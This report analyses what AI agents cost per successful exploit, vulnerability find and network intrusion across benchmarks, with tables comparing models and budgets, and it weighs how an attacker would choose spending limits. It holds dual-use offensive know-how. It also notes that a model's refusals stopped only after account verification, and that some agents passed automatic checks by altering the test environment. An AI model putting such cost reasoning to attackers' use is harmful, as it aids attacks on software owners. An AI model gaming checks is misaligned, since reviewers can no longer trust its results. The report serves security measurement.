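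Other work favours letting an agent run for a while, then starting afresh. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 14 open-ended programming and machine-learning problems, where each solution receives a score that the agent can keep improving. They rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess. Starting afresh repeatedly and keeping the best result gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten equal attempts beats a single separate attempt ten times out of eleven. Agents that kept working on the same attempt often gained points faster than this at first, but more slowly after tens of millions of tokens.

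For the model Kimi K2.7 on a packing puzzle, the change came at 38 million tokens, so the predicted best use of 100 million tokens was three sessions. Three sessions did rate higher than the alternatives, by 264 rating points over one long session and 355 over ten short ones. This implies that three sessions would win about 82% and 89% of the comparisons, respectively.

Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent commits early to an approach and then struggles to abandon it, so starting over is more useful than continuing. It is hard to know when to restart, though. The turning point for a whole group of tasks did not match the one for the packing puzzle, so an attacker can't safely apply a benchmark's spending limit to a new target.

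*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gives another example of diminishing returns. On a machine-learning task, doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Running two separate 6-hour sessions and keeping the better result would raise the average by about 3.4 points. Two agents working as a team on different approaches gained 5.4 points.

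For tasks that either succeed or fail, Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a rule for choosing the limit when the total budget is fixed. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the best choice is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*

If each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *B* pays for *B* / *c* independent runs, and each dollar lowers the logarithm of the chance that they all fail by −ln(1 − *p*) / *c*. When *p* is small, −ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p*, so maximizing this amount gives the same choice as minimizing the cost per success, *c* / *p*. At higher success rates the two rules can give different choices.

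Suppose a short run costs $2 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a long one costs $6.20 and succeeds 60% of the time. The short run has the lower expected cost per success, at $10.00 against $10.33. But $25 buys either 12 short runs, with a 93% chance of at least one success, or four long runs, with a 97% chance. Short runs are therefore better for an attacker who has many targets or will keep paying until a run succeeds, while long runs are better for one with $25 and a single target.

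Dong and Shigida tested their rule on 216 competitive programming problems, with $2 to spend on each. Repeated single answers did better than an agent that could run and debug its code, even when the agent's budget was split across three separate runs. The agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of requests. They don't claim that this carries over to interactive work, and a model can't break into a network with a single answer. Their result is still relevant to hacking because the spending limit with the lowest cost per success may be well below the point where an agent stops improving.

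### How the limit changes the measured trend

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it increasingly understates models' progress as they learn to do longer tasks. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the horizon became about seven times as long.

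The frontier trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the horizon at the lower limit doubled every 4.7 months, the horizon at the higher limit doubled about every 2.9 months, and the sevenfold gap between them would have been about 2.4-fold a year earlier. This calculation is rough because AISI estimated the 4.7-month doubling time from data covering a longer period.

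At the 85 cents per million tokens that AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a run costs at most about $2 at the lower limit and $43 at the higher one. The two trends therefore show what an attacker can do with very little money and with a modest budget. Agents have improved quickly at both limits, but faster at the higher one. Their progress at the higher limit is also harder to measure, because success rates without the lower limit were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons by its earlier method.

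Redwood Research analyzed METR's software tasks and reached a conclusion that seems to differ from AISI's. Even with AI spending on each task capped at 1/32 of what a human would cost, the time horizon kept doubling about every three months, almost as fast as without the cap. But that cap rises with the length of the task. At $60 an hour for the human and 85 cents per million tokens, it allows about 2.2 million tokens for a one-hour task, close to AISI's lower limit, and about 26 million for a 12-hour task, ten times that limit. The two results are compatible because a budget that grows with the task hides much less progress than a fixed one.

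### Costs on Cybench

Tests on Cybench between May and July 2026 show what agents gain from a higher dollar limit. Each model attempted each of 39 tasks three times, for a total of 117 runs, and most models had a limit of $2.10 per run. Replaying the finished runs with a limit of $0.80 shows which successes would have been lost.

Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most from the higher limit. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 74.4%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 76.1% to 86.3%. GPT-5.5 rose only from 91.5% to 94.0%, because it solved most tasks for less than $0.80. Opus 4.8 tokens cost far more than V4 Flash tokens, so the same dollar limit buys much less work from Opus 4.8. Most models had found nearly all their solutions within about 50 tool calls, but V4 Flash was still finding new ones after 800.

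The published cost per success was $1.03 for V4 Flash at the higher limit and $0.42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures seem to be three times too high because they divide the cost of all three passes by the average number of successes in one pass. For V4 Flash, raising the limit added about four successes per pass at a published $4.60 each, or about $18 in total. Only 28 of the 117 runs across the three passes had not succeeded by $0.80, and each could spend at most another $1.30. The extra spending was therefore at most $36 over three passes, or an average of $12 per pass, so the $18 must cover all three.

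The table uses the corrected figures.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash, $0.80 limit | DeepSeek V4 Flash, $2.10 limit | GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.10 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 76.1% | 86.3% | 9.4% |
| Successes in 117 runs | 89 | 101 | 11 |
| Total cost | about $16 | about $35 | about $1.50 |
| Cost per success | $0.18 | $0.34 | $0.14 |

The higher limit brought 12 more successes for about $18, or $1.53 each. That is 4.5 times the average cost of a success at the higher limit and more than eight times the average at the lower one. An attacker who only wants the most successes per dollar would stop V4 Flash at $0.80 or earlier. But $1.53 is still very little money, and some of the extra successes may be on tasks that V4 Flash never solves at the lower limit.

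GPT-5.6 Sol looks like the best choice by cost per success alone, although it failed in more than 90% of its runs. It refused the task in 106 of its 117 runs, at almost no cost, and succeeded in the other 11. Thirteen days later, after OpenAI had verified the account for security work, the model succeeded in 87.2% of runs, although other changes on OpenAI's side may have contributed. Claude Fable 5 refused the task in all 117 runs, so it has no cost per success.

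An attacker without a verified account would get the low cost only on tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol accepts. If the model refuses the same tasks every time, retrying them costs little but never succeeds. The cost per success should therefore be reported with the success rate, and preferably with the number of refusals and the number of different tasks solved.

Agents with similar success rates can differ widely in cost. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and patch security bugs. In November, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 80.4% at $3.66 per test, GPT-6 Sol 78.0% at $1.34 and Gemini 4 Argon 77.9% at $5.11. If the scores are the share of tests passed, each success cost about $4.55 for Muse Wonder, $1.72 for GPT-6 Sol and $6.56 for Gemini 4 Argon. Muse Wonder scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-6 Sol but cost 2.7 times as much per test.

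Larger budgets generally helped the Cybench agents less when they investigated attacks than when they carried them out. The defensive test, Boss of the SOC, is a public exercise with 31 questions about two attacks recorded in computer logs. Doubling V4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9% of the available points, with a 95% interval for the change from −4.9 to +6.9 points. Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points from spending beyond $0.80, compared with 18.8 on Cybench. GPT-5.5 was an exception, gaining 6.9 points on the defensive test, more than it did on Cybench. Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, with 603 tool calls, while V4 Flash made 4,450 calls at the $2.10 limit. Extra calls often came after an agent had already missed the important evidence. The scores are probably inflated, because the exercise is old and public, and Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access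 to the logs.

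## What it costs to find and exploit software flaws

Published costs for one successful exploit range from about $0.10 to $2,000. The first estimates, from early 2024, were just under $10.

### The first estimates

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), GPT-4 agents attacked test websites without knowing which flaw each one contained. A run cost $4.19 on average and 42.7% of runs succeeded, so the average cost per successful hack was $9.81. The paper estimated that a security analyst would cost about $80 for the same work.

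Two months later, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 disclosed flaws, most of them in web applications. The average run used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens and cost $3.52. Since 40% of runs succeeded, each successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. The researchers compared this with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time, but they had assumed the half hour, and they warned that the figures only indicate a trend. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none of the flaws. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, the same tokens would cost $1.42 per run, even without caching.

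Without the descriptions, GPT-4 had to find each flaw before exploiting it. It exploited one of the 15 flaws, compared with 13 when it had the descriptions, with five attempts per flaw in both cases. The runs were nearly as long (an average of 21 actions instead of 24), so they probably cost about the same. One exploited flaw means between one and five successes in 75 runs, or $53 to $264 per success, which is 6 to 30 times the cost with the descriptions.

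### Disclosed flaws

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Hackers had already exploited all of them for a Google reward programme. The agent received the fix for each flaw, which shows where the mistake was, and had to write a program that crashed an unpatched kernel. It had ten hours and no spending limit.

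GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded on 56 flaws at an average of $4.02 per attempt. GPT-5.1 Codex, at a medium setting, succeeded on 47 at an average of $4.66 per attempt. Including failed attempts, each success cost $7.18 with Codex Max and $9.91 with Codex. Successful attempts cost almost the same with both models ($2.49 and $2.57), so nearly all of the difference came from failures. Codex Max failed less often, and its failures were cheaper ($5.96 against $6.52).

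Repeated runs raised the number of reproduced flaws from 56 to 64. If one more attempt at each of the 44 failures produced all eight extra successes, each of those successes cost about $29, four times the original average. The cost was higher if it took several rounds of attempts.

Quantro Security (2026), a company that sells AI agents for security work, published a much larger test in July. Its agents built working exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 disclosed flaws, or 72%, at a median of $2.83 and 11 minutes per exploit. Loginsoft, which checked the method and findings, also supplied data for the study. Quantro gains from the attention that cheap exploits attract, because it released two free tools with the report, one of which uses the same agents.

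The $2.83 is the cost of a successful exploit and excludes spending on the 846 flaws the agents failed to exploit. In the kernel tests, a failed run cost about 2.4 times as much as a successful one. At the same ratio, Quantro's cost per success would be about $5.50 with failures included. The true figure is probably higher, because a few expensive runs usually pull the mean above the median.

Quantro's median exploit used 308,000 tokens, which implies a price of about $9 per million tokens. That is roughly ten times what AISI paid for its long runs with Claude. The difference may be because Quantro's runs were too short to gain much from caching, or because its token count leaves out the history that the agent rereads.

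Quantro argues that attackers used to ignore most flaws because exploits were expensive to write, and that this protection is now gone. Public records don't yet show the effect. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026 but the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed.

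### Exploits for hardened software

Modern browsers and operating systems have defences that make a flaw hard to exploit even when an attacker knows exactly where it is. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests agents on 869 tasks covering ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to build a working exploit. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within two hours and GPT-5.5 solved 120. With the defences on, agents solved substantially fewer tasks, but they still solved some.

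In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 129 tasks at an average of $35.43 per task attempted. If that average covers the whole benchmark, the cost per successful exploit was about $239. GPT-5.6 cost about $147 per task.

Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold in which several agents pursue different ideas in parallel and share what they learn. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, it solved 79 of the 225 tasks it attempted, at $4.80 per task. The paper reports 18.94 exploits per $1,000, or $53 per exploit, but this seems to be calculated as if the agents had attempted all 869 tasks. Counting only the tasks attempted, an exploit cost about $14. With GLM-5.3, the scaffold solved 157 of 485 tasks at $20.91 per task, or $65 per exploit.

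The attempted tasks may have been easier than the rest, which would make $14 too low for the whole benchmark. A cautious estimate is $53 per exploit, which assumes that the other 644 tasks would cost the same to attempt and produce no successes. That is still less than a quarter of GPT-5.5's $239.

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes Sean Heelan's experiments with a flaw that his agent had found in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios with different defences and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, most of them in under an hour.

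Heelan ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 needed more tokens for the hardest scenario, which it solved in a run that used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150. If Opus 4.5 spent the full $300 or so for ten runs on a scenario it never solved, a success there would cost at least about $100.

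QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan warns that his results don't prove that agents can exploit those larger engines. In early 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the flaws that the model had already found in Firefox and spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit them. Two succeeded, at a cost of about $2,000 each, but only in a test version without the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it, which would be around $200.

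Claude Mythos Preview did better against hardened software, but each exploit was expensive. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The paper describes two of these exploits, each of which gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

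Both figures are for exploits that Carlini and colleagues chose because they best showed what the model could do, so most of the others probably cost less. More than half of the attempts worked, so counting failures would at most double the cost per success if failures cost as much as successes. At $60 an hour, $1,000 to $2,000 pays for two to four days of an expert's work. A skilled researcher used to need days to weeks to write such an exploit, so the agent clearly saves time but may not save much money.

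### Unknown flaws

An agent searching for unknown flaws spends much of its budget on software with no flaws it can exploit. Xiao and colleagues measured this cost on smart contracts. They started with 9.4 million contracts created over six months and kept those that issued a common type of token, had been traded recently, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available to trade. This left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws.

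In October 2025, GPT-5 ran once on each contract in a simulation, at an average cost of $1.22 per run and $3,476 in total. It found two exploitable flaws, at an average cost of $1,738 each, and exploiting them would have brought in an average of $1,847 each. That left a profit of $109 per exploit before any other costs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found two flaws, worth the same in total.

GPT-5 roughly broke even. At $1.22 per run and $1,847 in income per exploit, an attacker needs to find one exploitable contract in about 1,500 to cover the cost, and GPT-5 found one in 1,425. Because it found only two, the 95% interval for the cost per find is roughly $480 to $14,000. The income is also uncertain. One flaw was worth $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money. A real attacker independently found the other flaw and took about $1,000 four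 days after the agent found it.

Better filtering would have changed the result more than a better model would have. Removing half of the 2,849 contracts without losing either find would have cut the cost per find to $869 and raised the profit per find from $109 to $978. A find costs much less when every contract has a flaw. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested agents on 541 such cases, drawn from real attacks. Looking for the flaw cost between 5 cents and $1.77 per case, and most models scored between 31% and 38% regardless of cost. If the score is the share of flaws found, a find cost at most about $6.

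Carlini and colleagues searched one large, carefully audited program at a time. They ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, directing different runs at different files, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious find was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

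The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Finding a flaw that serious meant paying for the whole search, which cost under $20,000. If the "several dozen" flaws it found number 36 to 60, the average find cost at most $330 to $560. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 costs 60% less per token, so the same OpenBSD runs would now cost under $8,000.

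Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable flaws in several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, but could not turn any of them into a remote exploit. If each scan cost about as much as on OpenBSD, Anthropic spent at least $60,000. When every attempt fails, the cost of a success can be estimated at no less than about a third of the money spent, so a remote Linux exploit would have cost at least $20,000.

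Less carefully written software is much cheaper to search. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes how researchers at the security firms TrendAI and CHT Security used AI agents to find more than 300 critical flaws in 72 hours. The flaws were in add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites. Steven Yu of TrendAI estimated the cost at about $20 per flaw.

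Yu cautions against expecting to find a flaw in any given WordPress site for $20. There are more than a million plugins, many written by volunteers with no budget for security, and he doubts that other software would yield flaws as cheaply. The $20 figure is also hard to reconcile with the project's log, which shows about 222 million tokens. At $20 each, 300 flaws would cost $6,000, or $27 per million tokens, which is more than Anthropic charges for output from Claude Opus 5. The log may cover only part of the project, or the $20 may include more than tokens.

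*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) reports the lowest costs. Its agents used GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap model, to search JavaScript packages for flaws, write exploits and test them automatically. They produced valid exploits for 84% of 517 older packages with documented flaws that the agents were not told about. The average cost was 9 cents per package, or 11 cents per success.

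The agents did worse on 260 packages from December 2025, which the researchers picked because a text search had flagged suspicious code in them. They produced valid exploits for 36, or 14%. At 9 cents per package, each success cost about 64 cents. The real cost was probably somewhat higher, because the newer packages tend to be larger and cost rises with size.

### Web challenges with and without a named target

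*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research, part of the cloud security company Wiz, and Irregular, compares searches with and without a named target. They built ten test websites based on real break-ins and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro try to break into them. The agents knew which site to attack but not what flaws it had.

All three models solved the same nine challenges. Counting failed runs, six of the challenges cost less than $1 per success. The other three cost about $3 to $7 per success, since each run cost around $2 and 30% to 60% of runs succeeded. For comparison, the rewards listed for flaws like those in the solved challenges ranged from $2,000 to $27,500.

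Wiz and Irregular then gave the agents only the domain that hosted all the sites. The cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and the agents no longer solved all nine. They jumped between sites, tested for superficial problems and often abandoned promising leads, whereas a human tester concentrated on whatever looked interesting. A success still cost $1 to $10, partly because the domain contained many vulnerable sites. A far smaller share of the smart contracts that GPT-5 scanned were vulnerable, and each success there cost hundreds of times as much.

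An agent did worse than a person in a real incident, when Wiz detected suspicious activity on a customer's server and wanted to know how the attacker got in. The agent started from three known web directories and found nothing after an hour and about 500 tool calls. A human investigator searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes, which is $5 of labor at $60 an hour.

### The figures side by side

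The table lists the measurements from cheapest to most expensive. An asterisk marks figures calculated above from the published numbers. "Knew the flaw" means the agent received a description of the flaw, a fix for it or an input that triggers it. Unless noted in the table, dollar figures cover tokens for all runs, including failed ones, and exclude the cost of labor, servers and building the scaffold.

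| Task | Model and date | Knew the flaw? | What the dollars cover | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit older Node.js packages | GPT-5-mini, 2026 | No | All runs | 84% | $0.11* |
| Exploit new Node.js packages | GPT-5-mini, 2026 | No | All runs | 14% | $0.64* |
| Break into nine test websites | Three models, late 2025 | No | All runs | 30–60% on the hardest three | Under $1 to $10 |
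| Exploit 3,029 disclosed flaws | Unnamed, July 2026 | Yes | Median of successes | 72% | $2.83; with failures, about $5.50* |
| Crash the Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, February 2026 | Yes | All runs | 56% | $7.18* |
| Exploit 15 disclosed flaws | GPT-4, April 2024 | Yes | All runs | 40% | $8.80 |
| Hack test websites | GPT-4, February 2024 | No | All runs | 42.7% | $9.81 |
| Crash the Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex, February 2026 | Yes | All runs | 47% | $9.91* |
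| ExploitGym, 225 tasks | GLM-5.2, November 2026 | Yes | All runs | 35%* | $14* |
| Find flaws in WordPress plugins | Unnamed, 2026 | No | Unclear | – | About $20 |
| Exploit the 15 flaws without descriptions | GPT-4, April 2024 | No | All runs | 1–7%* | $53–$264* |
| ExploitGym, 485 tasks | GLM-5.3, November 2026 | Yes | All runs | 32%* | $65* |
| Hardest QuickJS scenario | GPT-5.2, 2026 | Yes | Four parallel runs | One success | About $150 |
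| ExploitGym, 869 tasks | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Yes | All runs | 15%* | $239* |
| Find flaws in OpenBSD | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | All runs | Several dozen finds in 1,000 runs | At most $330–$560* |
| Exploit two known Linux flaws | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Two successful runs | Over 50% | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 |
| Exploit new smart contracts | GPT-5, October 2025 | No | All runs | 0.07%* | $1,738 |
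| Exploit Firefox flaws | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Yes | All runs | Under 1%* | About $2,000 |

The cost of a successful attack varies more because of differences in success rates than because of differences in the cost of a run. A success on the new smart contracts cost about 2,700 times as much as one on the new Node.js packages. Each smart contract run cost 14 times as much, and the runs succeeded about 1/200 as often because nearly all the contracts had nothing for the agent to exploit. The success rate on Firefox was low for a different reason: every attempt started from a real flaw, but Opus 4.6 could hardly ever exploit one.

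Attackers would pay very different amounts for these successes, so the cheapest exploit in the table isn't necessarily the best value. Crashing a kernel is only the beginning of an exploit, while the two Linux exploits by Mythos Preview give an attacker full control. Most of the WordPress flaws affect a single plugin, whereas a browser flaw could expose millions of people.

Spending limits also make comparisons difficult. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test of exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, limits the number of turns agents take instead of the dollars they spend, because the prices of the models tested differ by a factor of ten. Lbath and colleagues, who collected more than 50,000 sources on AI and software flaws, conclude that published claims are rarely comparable because the tasks range from flagging suspicious code to delivering a finished fix.

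### Which figures can be compared across generations

The Firefox test gives the best comparison between two models. A month after Anthropic published the results for Opus 4.6, Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on the same flaws with Mythos Preview, and the number of working exploits rose from 2 to 181. They did not report the cost. Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus 4.6, so if it made as many attempts and used as many tokens, the test cost about $20,000, or $110 per exploit, compared with $2,000 for Opus 4.6. The cost per exploit would have stayed the same only if the test had cost about $362,000.

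This 18-fold fall in cost occurred between two models released a few months apart, even though the price per token rose. The fall was this large partly because Opus 4.6 had a success rate close to zero, which made a 90-fold improvement possible.

The two kernel results come from models of the same generation and show a smaller effect. On ExploitGym, the cost per task roughly quadrupled from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower price than GPT-5.5, so the newer model must have used many more tokens. It would have to solve about 535 of the 869 tasks to match GPT-5.5's cost per exploit.

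The GLM results are harder to compare because the parallel scaffold attempted a different number of tasks with each model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, both models attempted the full benchmark, and GLM-5.2 solved 39 tasks while GLM-5.3 solved 130. The cost per exploit therefore fell unless GLM-5.3 cost more than 3.3 times as much to run.

The 2024 and 2026 figures for disclosed flaws don't show a trend because the targets differed in difficulty. The cost was $8.80 per exploit with GPT-4, which was mostly attacking web applications, and $7.18 per kernel crash with GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The Linux kernel is one of the more difficult targets for any researcher. Evaluators tend to choose tasks that the newest models can only just do, and those tasks may keep costing several dollars or more even while the cost of any one of them falls quickly.

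### When checking costs more than finding

Someone usually has to check whether a reported flaw is real. In the WordPress project, agents first tested each suspected flaw on a running copy of the software, which removed more than 80% of the false alarms. The researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes each. At $60 an hour, this adds $30 to $60 per flaw to the $20 that Yu estimated for finding it. Checking 300 flaws takes 150 to 300 hours, and Yu called this review the main bottleneck.

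Automatic checks can also pass exploits that would not work in practice. In the study of new Node.js packages, 84 exploits passed the automatic test, but the researchers inspected them and found only 36 valid. In some of the others, the agent had created the weakness itself by changing the test environment, or had used internal code that an outside attacker can't reach. Even if each inspection took only five minutes, checking all 84 would cost $420, or about $12 per valid exploit, compared with 64 cents for the tokens.

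The amount of checking depends on how reliable the model is. Forescout, a security company, ran eight models five times each to find serious flaws in OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Only five of the 40 runs identified a real flaw of the required kind, while 28 reported a false one and seven reported nothing. The table shows what it would cost to check these reports at half an hour each and $60 an hour.

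| | Runs that reported a flaw | Correct reports | Cost of checking per correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 3 | $50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 1 | $90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 1 | $120 |
| All eight models | 33 | 5 | $198 |

Forescout's tests with DeepSeek V3.2 cost less than 70 cents per task. If that is the cost of each run, the tokens for all five runs cost less than $3.50, compared with $90 for checking. Someone who pays for human checks would often save money by using a more expensive model that raises fewer false alarms.

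Forescout also used a scaffold that combines agents with conventional scanning tools. It raised 72 alerts about the latest version of OpenNDS and discarded 66 of them. Another agent then tested the remaining six on a running copy and rejected four, which left two real flaws. Having a person check all 72 alerts, at half an hour each, would have cost $1,080 in labour per real flaw.

Some kinds of flaw are much easier to check than others. A standard tool can reliably detect when a program misuses memory, and Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports they sent to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, were genuine. Mozilla's developers still had to read them. By the time Anthropic's researchers had verified and submitted the first report, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. There is no comparable test for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in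 the wrong people.

Newer models may need less supervision. Security professionals hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic also reports that Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs with the model and considers the model's false alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Neither result includes the cost of the remaining checking.

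Most of this cost falls on defenders. A researcher who reports a flaw has to convince the software's maker that it is real, and the maker has to fix it without breaking anything else. Attackers only need an exploit that works. In Heelan's experiments, a program checked whether each exploit had done something that QuickJS should not allow, so no person had to. In the smart contract scan, the agent's balance at the end of the run was enough to show whether an exploit had worked. An attacker who can build such a test pays little more than the price of the tokens, while a defender can need an hour of skilled work on the same flaw before anyone begins to repair it.

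## What it costs to break into networks and live websites

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. To take over a company's network, the attacker then has to collect passwords, find further weaknesses and move between machines, often over dozens of steps. Most of the evidence on how often AI agents manage this comes from simulated networks. Real attackers don't publish their records, but in October 2026 a researcher found a group that had left its records publicly accessible on the internet.

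### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a 32-step, 20-hour corporate intrusion. The agent starts with access to a small company network and has to explore it and take it over completely. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs with a limit of 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

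Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps each. An attacker might gain something from a run that stops at step 18, but it does not count as a completed intrusion.

In May 2026, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial site, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the office part of that network.

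List prices give a rough estimate of the cost of a completed intrusion. AISI paid 85 cents per million tokens with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times as high, which would bring that to $4.25. GPT-5.5 has the same input and cached prices as those Opus models and charges slightly more for output, so 85 cents is a fair approximation for it. Without caching, almost every token would cost the full input price, $25 per million for Mythos Preview and $5 for GPT-5.5.

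The number of tokens is less certain. The lower figures in the table assume that successful runs used 30 million tokens, the fewest any model has used to finish, and that failed runs used the full 100 million. The higher figures assume that every run used 100 million.

| | Completed | Tokens per completed intrusion | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 263–333 million | $1,120–$1,420 | $6,600–$8,300 |
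| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 97–167 million | $410–$710 | $2,400–$4,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 263–333 million | $220–$280 | $1,300–$1,700 |

An expert's 20 hours would cost about $1,200, about as much as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. GPT-5.5 cost about a fifth as much, because it completed the intrusion as often as that checkpoint at a fifth of the price per token. If failed runs ended before reaching the limit, these model costs are too high.

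### Three completions or six

The price stayed the same between the two checkpoints, while the success rate doubled. If the average run also cost the same, the cost per success halved. The table's higher estimate shows this case, falling from $1,420 to $710. The lower estimate falls further, from $1,120 to $410, because successful runs stop early, which makes the average run cheaper for a model that succeeds more often.

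Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to show that the improvement is real. If the nine successes were scattered at random across the two groups of ten runs, they would split 6 to 3, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is roughly 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. The Cooling Tower results make it more likely that the newer checkpoint is better, but they don't show by how much.

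If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to $425 a run with caching, those runs would cost up to $17,000 per checkpoint.

The Last Ones is also an easy target in some respects. AISI notes that the network has no active defenders and that an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access, but leaves open whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

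### A hardened network

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The agent starts on a machine that can reach the network, but it has no login for the company's systems and has to gain administrative control of the research division.

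GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. AISI had spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models cost about $10 to $11 per hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

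GPT-6.2 Astra also has lower list prices than GPT-6 Astra, and the effect of those prices can be roughly separated from the effect of using fewer tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost divided by its median number of tokens is about $2.30 per million. That matches its list prices if about a quarter of the tokens were fresh input and the rest cached, or if about 5% were output and the rest cached. Either mix would cost about $3.30 per million at GPT-6 Astra's prices. If GPT-6 Astra used a similar mix, its $429 paid for around 130 million tokens. On that assumption, lower prices cut the cost by a factor of about 1.4, and fewer tokens cut it by a factor of about 1.8.

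GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its cost per success is the same as the cost of a successful run, apart from the difference between a median and a mean. But that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at which a success would cost about $230 if failed runs cost as much as successful ones. Engadget reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but an attacker can't count on that price, since it is the best of 12 runs.

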